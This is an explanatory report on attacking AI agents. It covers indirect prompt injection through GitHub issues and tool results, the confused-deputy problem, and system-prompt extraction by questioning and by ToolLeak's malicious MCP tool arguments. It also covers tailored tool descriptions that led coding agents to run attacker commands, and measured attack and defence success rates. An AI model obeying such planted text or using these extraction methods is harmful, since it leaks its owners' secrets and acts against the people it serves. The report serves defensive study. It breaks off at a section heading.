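# How Knowledge of an AI Agent's Workings Is Used to Attack It

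## What an AI agent consists of and what it trusts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary computer functions such as reading a file, running a command, fetching a web page or posting a message. Misleading text that could make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent publish a password, because the agent acts with whatever access its owner gave it. To cause this, an attacker has to know or guess which inputs the agent acts on without further checking, and much of this information is in public code and documentation.

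### One issue, from arrival to label

A small and common example is sorting "issues" on the code-hosting site GitHub by attaching labels such as "bug" or "question". Issues are short posts that report bugs or make requests, and anyone with an account can write one on a public project. GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), a tour of the agents that one GitHub team runs on its own code, treats this sorting as the "hello world" of the field, the simple exercise newcomers start with.

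Labeling issues does not strictly require a model. In one example from GitHub's documentation, a fixed command adds the label "triage" to every issue that opens. The command uses only the issue's number, so what the author wrote has no effect. An agent has to read the text to choose a fitting label, so a stranger's words become part of its input.

Suppose a stranger opens issue 412 to report that an app crashes on its settings page. A workflow file in the repository (the project's store of code) lists new issues as a trigger, so GitHub starts a job on a CI runner, a machine that runs the project's automated jobs. The job holds a repository token, a credential that lets software act on the project. GitHub creates a new token for each job, limits it to that repository and lets it expire when the job ends, which on GitHub's own machines is within six hours. Other secrets on the runner may last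 longer. Microsoft (2026) lists cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services among those a runner may receive.

Software on the runner now assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, here to pick one of seven labels and to skip issues that somebody is already handling. It then adds the tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and which arguments it takes, followed by the title and body of issue 412. The model's output is also text, here a request to call the labelling tool with the arguments "412" and "bug", so nothing has changed on GitHub yet. The software checks the request against its permission rules, makes the call using the repository token, and appends the result, a line confirming the label, to the input. It then sends the full input to the model again. This time the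 model produces a closing message instead of a tool call, and the loop stops.

Real set-ups differ a lot in how much power they give this loop. GitHub Next's version gives the job permission only to read issues and passes on only comments and labels from a fixed list of seven. Anthropic's documentation asks projects that install its GitHub app for read and write access to files, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), since the same app also writes code. Labelling needs far less access, but it does need to be open to outsiders, or it would miss most of the issues worth sorting. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues shipped with a setting that let any user start it.

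### The model and the harness

In all of this, the model twice received a long text and produced a short one. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, did everything else. It consists of the tools, the permission rules, any memory kept between sessions, the sandbox (limits on files, processes and network that the operating system enforces regardless of the model's output) and the loop that runs them.

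Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose harness is open source. Codex builds its first input from a list of tool definitions, the standing instructions, a description of the sandbox, instructions gathered from several places on the user's machine, and a note on the current folder, followed by what the user typed. After every tool call, the harness appends the output and queries the model again. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, must provide their own protection, so an agent described as sandboxed may have tools that run outside the sandbox.

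Isolation is even weaker on a CI runner. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a GitHub job shares one trust domain by default. An agent that can run commands can therefore also look for the credentials of other software in the same job.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text turned into numbers (unrelated to the repository token). Before each query, software joins the system prompt, the request and all tool results into a single sequence of tokens. Only special role markers show where the developer's text ends and a tool result begins. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that the model has no separate channel for instructions. It processes a sentence from a stranger's email through the same mechanism as a sentence from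 the developer.

This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Issue 412, for example, could contain another paragraph asking the software that sorts issues to do something besides label them. Microsoft found texts of this kind in real issues, inside HTML comments, which the browser hides from a human reader but which remain in the raw text that the agent receives. If the model requests the attacker's action, the harness gets a tool call in the usual format, which doesn't show where the instruction came from.

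Developers train models to give more weight to some roles than to others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well role markers work when the wording of a passage suggests a different role. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took a conversation about gardening and marked all of it as user text. For passages in the style of a model's own reasoning, the classifier still assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role and 2% to the user role. In a separate run of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.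 The gardening result comes from one small open model. Ye and colleagues repeated the measurements on others, but the method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed commercial models.

Databases have a similar problem, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the server runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token. He regards training models to give some roles priority over others as an attempt to add the distinction between commands and text to a technology that lacks it.

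### The confused deputy

The harm comes from combining this weakness with authority, a combination that computer security called a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had let a compiler write to files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. A user who had "come to know" the name of the billing file gave it as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the records.

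The user had no right to touch that file. The compiler did, and Hardy's diagnosis is that it drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way of expressing which of them it meant to use for a given write. A confused deputy in general is a program with authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. (It is also an early case of the knowledge mattering. The trick required a file name, and Hardy doesn't tell us how the user got it.)

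The labelling agent fits the description closely. The person who opened issue 412 cannot change anything in the repository, but the agent can. The agent works from a text that contains both the maintainer's wishes and that person's. Levi's *GitLost* describes a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows that researchers at the security company Noma found and demonstrated in 2026. By posting an issue in an organisation's public repository, an outsider could get the agent to disclose data from the organisation's private repositories. The attack required an agent with wider read access than a token for a single repository gives.

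Hardy proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it, so that the compiler could write debugging output only where the user was entitled to send it. David C accepts that such remedies work for classical confused deputies but calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks the designer should assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what the deputy can do.

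### What the labelling agent trusts

An agent makes a trust assumption when its design treats some input, command, file or component as safe. The labelling agent makes at least seven, and different people can write to each of the things it trusts.

| What the agent relies on | What it takes for granted | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | They define the job | The harness vendor; anyone with write access to the repository |
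| User's request | It expresses what the owner wants | Here the maintainer who set up the job; in workflows that answer comments, any commenter whom the settings admit |
| Project files | They describe the project and its conventions | Maintainers; outsiders whose changes a maintainer accepts |
| Tool descriptions | They are true | The harness vendor; the operator of any connected MCP server |
| Tool results | They are information for the task | For issues and comments, anyone with a GitHub account |
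| Its own earlier output | It came from sound reasoning | The model, which may have copied or summarised a stranger's text |
| Allowlisted commands and hosts | Using them does no harm | Vendor and maintainer write the list; the model fills in the arguments, and outsiders may publish on the hosts |

Issue text is the obvious route for an attack, and a careful developer will at least warn the model about it. Trust in some of the other rows is less secure than it looks. Coding agents treat a file called AGENTS.md as instructions from the project, on the assumption that the project's developers wrote it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes how a website can save such a file to a user's computer without any approval. Bolin notes that MCP servers can change the list of tools they offer during a conversation. An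 allowlist, the list of commands, hosts or tools that the agent may use without asking, records somebody's judgement at the time of writing, but other parts of the harness may later rely on it for more than that judgement covered (a trust handoff).

### What an attacker may know

Knowledge of an agent can mean knowledge of its model, its harness or one particular target, and an attacker who has one kind may not have the others.

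With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and gradients and can compute which changes to a text would make the output they want more likely. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. Outsiders have black-box access to the labelling agent if it runs on a commercial model, but if it runs on an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Software testers also use "white-box" to mean having a program's source code. Microsoft's researchers use the term in that sense for their work on Anthropic's GitHub agent, which did not require the model's weights.

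Knowledge of the harness covers its tools, the form of its prompts, its permission rules and its defaults. Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows all of this, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is known. This assumption is nearly true for the labelling agent, because its workflow file is in the public repository, where anyone can read which event starts the agent and which tools it has.

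The remaining kind is instance knowledge, which is what an attacker knows about one particular target: its user, task, files and data. Hofer and colleagues treat it as independent of access to the model, and compare an attacker who knows the exact task and file names with one who must write one text that works across many unknown tasks. An attacker can learn little of this about a private email assistant, since a stranger can't tell what its owner will ask next. Almost all of it is public for the labelling agent, which does the same job for every issue, on files that everyone can read. The main thing left for an attacker to learn is the values of the agent's secrets.

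### Persuading the model and breaking the harness

Some attacks work only if the model complies, so their success is a matter of chance. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, a Japanese news item, summarises a study by researchers at the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel. They found 2,281 issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub that contained hidden text for AI systems. Most were harmless, and 67% were notes that teams had left for their own agents, but 43 were attacks on other people's agents. When the researchers replayed those 43 against five models, four never complied. The fifth, a small, fast model of the kind that projects tend to choose for sorting issues in bulk, complied with eight. A determined attacker would adapt the wording to the model, so the other four models' resistance to these old attacks is only weak evidence that they are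 safe.

Other attacks exploit a mistake in the code and don't need to persuade the model. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, relays a report of at least 83 posts to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on one September day. Each contained a hidden command that would run only if the project's workflow pasted the text of the post directly into shell code. Radware found signs that this had happened in two cases. The model's judgement can't prevent this kind of attack, because the command runs without the model.

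Flaws in code have an established system of record. A CVE is a public identifier for one software flaw, and CVSS is a scale that rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-102437, for instance, identifies a flaw in a Git client for people who work with coding agents. GitLab's *Kritische Lücke ConfigPoisoning in DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) explains that settings stored in a repository can name a program for Git to run, and that the client blocked several such settings but missed one, so merely viewing the changes to a file could run an attacker's command. A comment in the client's own source code had pointed out the gap. The entry lists an affected product and a version that fixes the flaw. A model's tendency to follow a well-phrased request is harder to record this way, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

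Attackers can combine persuading the model with exploiting a flaw in the harness. In the flaw that Microsoft found in Anthropic's GitHub agent, the shell tool ran in isolation with secrets removed from its environment, but the file-reading tool did not. Text in a GitHub issue could therefore persuade the model to read a file that contained a secret. Anthropic fixed the flaw in May 2026 by changing the harness, which left the model as persuadable as before. The AI Incident Database records a reported case with more serious results at Cline, a maker of coding agents. An unknown actor exploited the company's issue-sorting agent, and then a weakness in how its runners shared stored files, to obtain publishing credentials. In February 2026 someone used one of these credentials to release an unauthorised version of Cline's software.

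Academic work has mostly studied attacks that persuade the model. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with attacks through the model's input, while 4.7% dealt with tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. These figures don't measure how often each kind of attack succeeds, but they do mean that much of the evidence on harness flaws comes from security companies and agent vendors.

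## How outsiders learn how an agent works

The workings of commercial agents are more private than those of the labelling agent. Outsiders learn about them by methods ranging from reading the manual to experimenting on their own copy. Nearly all of what they learn is about the harness, and it doesn't include a closed model's weights or instance knowledge.

### Documentation and published defaults

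Vendors have to tell customers how to set up an agent, and attackers can learn a lot from the same pages. For example, GitHub's published limits on repository tokens also show what a stolen token could do and for how long. Manuals tend to list an agent's tools, the actions that need a person's approval, and the default settings.

Developers publish much less about their defences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was public about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It has 45 entries for each agent, and 227 of the 1,350 entries had no public information. More than half of these gaps concerned safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Developers had documented a sandbox or similar isolation for nine agents, and only four agents had a system card (a report on risks and tests) that covered the agent itself as well as its model. By contrast,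 developers had documented support for MCP, which is a selling point, for 20 agents. An outsider could therefore usually learn whether an agent accepts outside tools, but much less often what limits the damage if a tool is malicious.

An empty entry means that the annotators found no public information, so the safeguard may still exist. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. Still, the differences between developers are large. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

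### Open-source code

Seven of the 30 agents have an open harness, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The code shows the exact wording of the prompts, the order in which the harness applies its permission rules, and what happens when no rule matches. Comments can be as useful as the code, as was the one describing the gap in DeepSeek-Reasonix. Some developers publish only the instructions, as xAI did when it put its Grok assistant's system prompt on GitHub.

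Even the complete harness code is not enough to predict how the model will behave. For example, a reader can see that the harness lets the model call a certain tool without approval, but has to experiment to find out which wording will make the model call it. The repository also lacks each user's settings and anything that runs only on the vendor's servers.

### Unpacking an installed package

Users of a closed agent often have most of its harness on their own disks. Anthropic writes Claude Code in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and distributes it through npm, a public registry of software packages. Before release, a build tool "minifies" the code by removing comments and replacing descriptive names with very short ones, which makes the code hard to read without changing how it runs.

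Minifying leaves the prompts intact, because the model has to receive them in plain words. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* quotes a commenter noting that Claude Code's prompts had always been in the program file as ordinary text, and VentureBeat confirms that anyone could extract them. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), outside developers had also reverse-engineered the tool before 2026, and Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice.

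Outsiders who unpack an agent's software can recover the full text of the prompts and, with patience, the logic of the permission rules. The code's original names and comments are missing, and the method does not work for parts of the agent that stay on the vendor's servers.

### The Claude Code leak of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the names and comments became public too. Version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code package included a source map, a debugging file that links minified code back to the original. Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs, generates source maps unless a developer turns them off. The 59.8 MB file pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage, and the archive contained about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in 1,906 files. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the find on X by about 4:23 UTC. (In California it was still the evening of 30 March, which may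 be why some accounts give that date.)

Anthropic withdrew the version, but by then people had forked the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. At the company's request, GitHub briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. This was more than Anthropic had intended, and it retracted the request for all but one repository. Meanwhile, programmers were using AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages.

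An Anthropic spokesperson called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (The Hacker News, 2026). The spokesperson added that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and that the company was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the package did not contain the model's weights. It also describes a similar leak in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems.

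The archive contained nearly everything an outsider could want to know about the harness. It included the complete permission logic, with separate rules for each of roughly 40 tools, and about 2,500 lines of validation code that ran every shell command through 23 checks in sequence. In source comments, developers warned that some of these checks had weak points. The code also showed which parts of a long conversation the harness keeps when it shortens the model's input, and it contained 44 switches for features Anthropic had not yet released.

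Sources disagree about how much of this was new. VentureBeat told companies that they had "just lost a layer of defense", while a commenter quoted by InfoQ thought that anyone who really wanted the code already had it. Both accept that the minified program was already public, but VentureBeat argues that the readable source removes the effort of research. That seems the better description, though it leaves open whether anyone used the leak in an attack. The benefit to attackers also shrinks with time, because each new release can make the leaked copy less accurate, and Anthropic had published more than a dozen in March alone.

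### Questioning the agent

An outsider who can't access the code can ask the agent about its instructions. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code for its system prompt, and it printed all 6,973 tokens. Its subagents (helpers that handle parts of a task for the main agent) initially refused the same request. The researchers then told the main agent to use a strategy designed for extraction and obtained the subagents' prompts as well.

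They turned the idea into JustAsk, in which a coding agent does the questioning. It appeared in January 2026, and they revised the paper in June. JustAsk has a fixed list of 28 strategies, half of which take one message and half a longer conversation. Some use unusual formats that the target's training may not have covered, and others play the model's training to be helpful against its training to keep instructions private. The program picks its next strategy by computing a score for each strategy *s*:

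score(*s*) = r̄ₛ + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*ₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the strategy's success rate, *n*ₛ is the number of times the program has tried it, and *N* is the total number of attempts. The second term is large for strategies with few trials. For example, after ten attempts, a strategy that worked three times out of six scores about 1.4, and one that failed on its only trial scores about 2.1, so the program tries the failed one again.

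Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts on each, and counted all 41 as extracted. The selection rule probably contributed little to this total, because 33 models answered a single direct question about their instructions. The other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, took several turns.

For most of these models, nobody outside the vendor has the real prompt to compare, so the researchers judged whether a prompt had been extracted by how consistent the model's answers were. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the answers were when they repeated one strategy and when they switched between strategies. They averaged the two measurements and counted a score of 0.7 or more as success. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.891 for repeated strategies and 0.856 for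 different ones, which gives an average of 0.874.

Consistency is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true text, because answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the study, eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one, whichever strategy the program used. Zheng and colleagues think these models learned the claim in training, from text that other companies' models had written. If so, a model can give a stable account of itself that doesn't come from its prompt.

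The same may be true of general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. 68% of the extractions contained little beyond such principles and a basic identity, and only the extraction from Grok was word for word. Zheng and colleagues also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. A model offered this way may have little hidden prompt to find, since the system prompt normally comes from whoever builds a product with it.

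The evidence is better where an extracted prompt can be checked against the actual one. For one of Claude Code's subagents, the researchers compared the extracted prompt with the one that Piebald AI had obtained more easily, by decompiling the npm package. The similarity was 0.94, and both versions contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. Grok's extracted prompt scored 0.89 against the version xAI had published. Among open-source agents, the extracted prompts scored 0.87 for Gemini CLI and only 0.67 for Codex.

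In a controlled test with a known prompt, consistency and similarity to that prompt rose together over a conversation, with a correlation of 0.94. This supports using consistency as a rough guide to accuracy when there is a real prompt to recover. It doesn't show that all 41 cases had one, or that a consistency of 0.7 means an accuracy of 0.7. Questioning can recover the substance of a production agent's instructions, but "41 out of 41" overstates what the study established.

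Outsiders who extract an agent's prompt usually get a paraphrase of its role, restrictions and tools. The paraphrase can't include the harness's own rules, such as Claude Code's 23 checks on shell commands, unless the prompt describes them.

### Attempts to keep the prompt secret

The most obvious defence is to add an instruction to the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models, using system prompts they had written themselves. Without any defence, the average similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt was 0.719. A simple "do not reveal" instruction lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described the known extraction strategies and how to respond to them lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

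Other defences work outside the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that screen each incoming request, filters that block answers overlapping with the prompt, and methods that replace the prompt with a disguised version or with internal numbers that the model can use but not easily quote. The paper's own system, AdvGuard, looks for a series of related questions. It first checks each message separately, then links messages with similar meanings into a graph and uses a trained classifier to detect patterns that look like an extraction attempt.

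AdvGuard kept word-for-word leakage of the whole prompt to 1% or less, and leakage of passages from it to between 1% and 9%, against two automated attacks that adjusted their questions to the replies. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. These are good results for a service that sees every message and can tell which ones belong to the same session. The study did not cover attackers who spread their questions over several accounts or who work through tools or retrieved documents.

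Hiding the prompt from people who ask the agent for it achieves little if the software runs on the customer's machine and the prompt is in the package. Secrecy makes more sense for prompts that stay on a server, although these still enter the model's input whenever someone uses the agent.

### Testing on one's own copy

An attacker can install the agent, connect tools to it and watch what it does. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, studied six coding agents this way: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They assumed the attacker has the same version as the victim. Since the vendor gives every customer the same built-in instructions, what the attacker learns from their own copy also applies to the victim's.

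ToolLeak, a method from Xie and colleagues, extracts an agent's system prompt through a tool call. The attacker writes a tool whose description lists the agent's own instructions as a required argument, then connects it to the agent through MCP. When the agent calls the tool, the model fills in the arguments from its input, which includes the system prompt. The harness then sends the completed call to the tool, where the attacker can read it. Models that refuse direct requests for their prompt often complied with this one. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that training against prompt leaks has concentrated on ordinary chat answers, while models treat filling in a tool argument as a routine task.

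They first tried this on simulated agents, which they made by giving models prompts that others had leaked. ToolLeak's output had a similarity of between 0.89 and 0.96 to those prompts, and no older method reached 0.70. Most of the older methods' scores were between 0.5 and 0.7, even though their output often consisted of refusals or loose fragments. It is therefore doubtful that the 0.587 left by the attack-aware instruction represents a serious leak, although Xie and colleagues used a different embedding model from Zheng's group, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

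The real products had no reference text, so Xie and colleagues pooled all the sentences that any method had extracted from a given agent and model, and measured what share of the pool each method had found in the best of its ten trials. ToolLeak did best on 18 of 25 agent-model pairs. An older method did best on two, and no method extracted anything on the other five, four of which were agents running GPT-5. On this measure, a method that finds only a small part of the prompt scores 100% if every other method finds nothing. But the researchers also checked the output by hand and found coherent instructions and tool descriptions. They tried two automatic detectors on ToolLeak's tool description, and neither flagged it as unusual.

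In the second phase, Xie and colleagues used what they had learned to make the agents run a command of their choice. The attacker must first get the victim to connect a malicious MCP tool. The tool's description gets the model to call it at the start of an ordinary task, and the tool then returns an instruction to run a command as if it were part of setup. They fitted the text to each agent by inserting the real name of its command tool, copying the format of its prompt and avoiding phrases likely to trigger a refusal. In the test, the user asked for a maze game, so the attacker needed no instance knowledge beyond which agent the victim was using. An attempt counted as a success if the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command.

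On the older releases, the attack worked at least sometimes on all 25 pairs, with success rates from 20% to 100%, and on 15 of them the rate was 80% or higher. The newer releases did much better. With the newest models, the attack failed in every attempt on 11 of 18 pairs. (Copilot is missing from this round because GitHub had stopped selling new individual subscriptions.) Some of the results make it possible to separate changes in the harness from changes in the model:

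| Agent | Old release, Sonnet 4.5 | New release, Sonnet 4.5 | New release, Sonnet 4.6 | New release, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | not offered |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the new releases of Claude Code and Cursor blocked most or all attempts, while those of Cline and Windsurf blocked none. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a change in Claude Code and Cursor, which now show the model only the names of outside tools at first, so the malicious description doesn't reach it. They call this separation the decisive defence and the model's own resistance insufficient. Their results for agents that run Gemini support the claim that separation is decisive. But Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 never ran the command in any agent, including Cline and Windsurf,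 so their own resistance was enough against this particular text. The researchers made only ten attempts with each pair of agent and model, and there is no sign that they reworked the text after it failed, so these results are weak evidence of how the two models would fare against a more persistent attacker.

The study does not test the attack without the leaked information. One comparison put all the same content in the tool description, which measures the benefit of also using the tool's result. Three others used texts from existing benchmarks and almost never succeeded, but those texts differed in wording and structure as well as lacking the agent's details. Measuring what the reconnaissance contributed would require testing the same two-part text with a generic tool name and format.

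No method extracted anything from the old release of Cursor running GPT-5, yet the attack on that combination succeeded in nine attempts out of ten. The details used in the attack presumably came from Cursor running another model. If so, one model's resistance to extraction does not protect a prompt that the vendor also gives to other models. The attack might also have worked without those details.

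## How much this knowledge helps an attacker, and whether secrecy protects

Xie and colleagues' tests don't show how much the leaked details helped the attacker. Hofer and colleagues come closer to measuring this, but only for model access and instance knowledge. They assumed throughout that the attacker had full knowledge of the harness, so their study can't show how much that knowledge helps.

### Knowing the model and knowing the task

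The tests ran in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues that simulates agents for office work, banking, travel booking and the chat service Slack. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and puts the attacker's text where a stranger's words would normally appear, such as the body of an email. A program then inspects the simulated accounts, so an attack meant to transfer money counts as a success only if the money moved, even if the agent announces a transfer. Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker tasks in each of the four areas, for 80 pairs in total.

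The study compared two ways of producing the attacker's text. The white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), surrounds the attacker's request with 30 filler tokens. It uses the target model's gradients to find replacement tokens that make the target more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, keeps the best replacement, and repeats this 800 times. The result mostly looks like gibberish. The black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs only the target's answers. One model writes several versions of the text in ordinary language, another scores the target's reply to each from 1 to 10, and the first then revises the highest-scoring versions.

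With instance knowledge, the attacker prepared a separate text for each pair. Without it, the attacker practised on 18 pairs from three of the four areas and then had to produce a single wrapper that would work with any request placed inside it. The table gives the attack success rate in both cases.

| Model under attack | How the attacker produced the text | Exact task known | One text for all tasks |
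|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GCG, using the weights | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, with GPT-5 as writer | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, with GPT-5-mini as writer | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, with GPT-5 as writer | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, with GPT-5-mini as writer | 2.8% | 0.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, GCG, which uses the weights, did about half as well as TAP, which doesn't. Hofer and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that picked its replacement tokens at random instead of following the gradients. This version succeeded in about 33% of runs on the two areas they tried, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. So the gradients, the main thing white-box access provides, gave no measurable benefit here. An attacker with the weights can also use TAP, so having them is never a disadvantage, and a better method might get more out of them.

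Knowing the exact task also made no difference when GPT-5 wrote the attacks on Qwen. Hofer and colleagues explain this partly by the agent's own input, which already contains the tool descriptions, the format for calling tools and whatever the agent has read so far. The attacker doesn't need to know these details, because the attacker's text only has to get the model to use them. For example, an attacker can ask for the user's latest invoice without knowing the file's name.

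I would not conclude from this that instance knowledge is worthless, and the third row of the table is the main reason.

When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the attack text, attacks on Qwen succeeded 36.6% of the time if the attacker knew the task and 10.7% if it had to write one general text for all cases. A more capable model made up for the missing knowledge. The comparison also favoured the general text in some ways. The search for it took about 2.4 hours per run, against 0.6 for a single pair, and the text still contained facts about the target because some of the attacker's requests included them (one was to delete the file with ID 13).

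GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The best method succeeded in 4.7% of runs, yet it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs. Hofer and colleagues describe this as success within four attempts, but each attempt was a fresh search whose text they then ran six times, so every pair had 24 chances. If each run had the same 4.7% chance of success, the share of pairs with at least one success would be

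1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁴ ≈ 69%

The real figure is less than half of that, which means the successes clustered. The attack never succeeded on most pairs but succeeded repeatedly on some. Knowing the exact task increased the clustering. The success rate per run was similar (4.5%), but the attack succeeded on only about 14% of pairs.

Knowing the agent's general line of work did matter against GPT-5. The general text had been developed on office work, banking and Slack tasks, and its success rate against GPT-5 fell to 0% on travel booking, whereas against Qwen it dropped little. Qwen often obeyed passages that posed as urgent system messages, while GPT-5 mostly ignored them. The attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like part of the task. Some were notices that a certain step had to come before the user's request. Others were bills that listed the attacker's account for payment, and writing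 a convincing one requires knowing that the agent handles bills.

Hofer and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can develop an attack on an open model and then use it on a closed one. They took GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models. The texts succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general texts reached a 7.7% success rate. Knowing that an agent runs on a relative of an open model is therefore useful to an attacker. However, the test used texts developed on only one model, and texts optimised on several models at once might work better on others.

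### Knowing names

An older experiment tested two facts that an attacker might guess, the user's name and the model's name. The standard attack text in *AgentDojo* claims to come from the user and addresses the model directly, so Debenedetti and colleagues varied the names in it and ran each version against GPT-4o in 629 tests. The attack succeeded 45.8% of the time with neutral words ("the model", "the user") and 47.7% with both names right, a difference of twelve tests that could easily be chance. A wrong guess roughly halved the success rate, to 23.2% when the user's name was wrong and 23.7% when the model's name was wrong.

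*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same model, using banking tasks in which the attacker wanted the user's personal data. Including both correct names raised the attack's success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%, and a wrong name lowered it only to 11.1%, a much smaller drop than in 2024. It's hard to say why the drop shrank, because the tasks and the attacker's aims were different. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Knowing the names made little difference in either experiment, and an attacker who doesn't know them can leave them out.

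### Tests on newer models

Hofer and colleagues attacked models from 2025. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and gave the attacker less information at the start: no weights, no system prompt and no knowledge of the user's request. The attacker controls one source that the agent reads and can see which tools the agent calls and what they return. After each failure, a program classifies the result as partly successful, detected or ignored, and a model rewrites the planted text using that classification and the history of earlier attempts.

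On 510 tests from *AgentDojo*, this attacker succeeded 17.5% of the time against GLM-5.1, 26.5% against MiniMax-M2.7, 32.4% against Qwen3.5-27B and 47.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The benchmark's fixed texts succeeded between 11.6% and 32.9% of the time against the same models. Qwen3-8B, the model that did the rewriting, is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

A separate experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, with a different benchmark, shows where the improvement came from. A plain request for a harmful action never worked. Rewriting the request after each failure raised the success rate to 18%, and starting from disguises that had worked in a public attack competition raised it to 24%. Doing both raised it to 67%. The attacker benefited from tricks that had worked elsewhere and from seeing how the target reacted, and neither depends on having read the target's prompt or code.

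Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, running it with a MiniMax model instead of Claude, and fully succeeded on five of nine goals. This is some evidence of how far the harness protects a weaker model, but it doesn't show how well Claude would resist the attacks. None of the four models in the main test comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google either, so the study has no result directly comparable to GPT-5's low rate.

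### Defences when the attacker knows them

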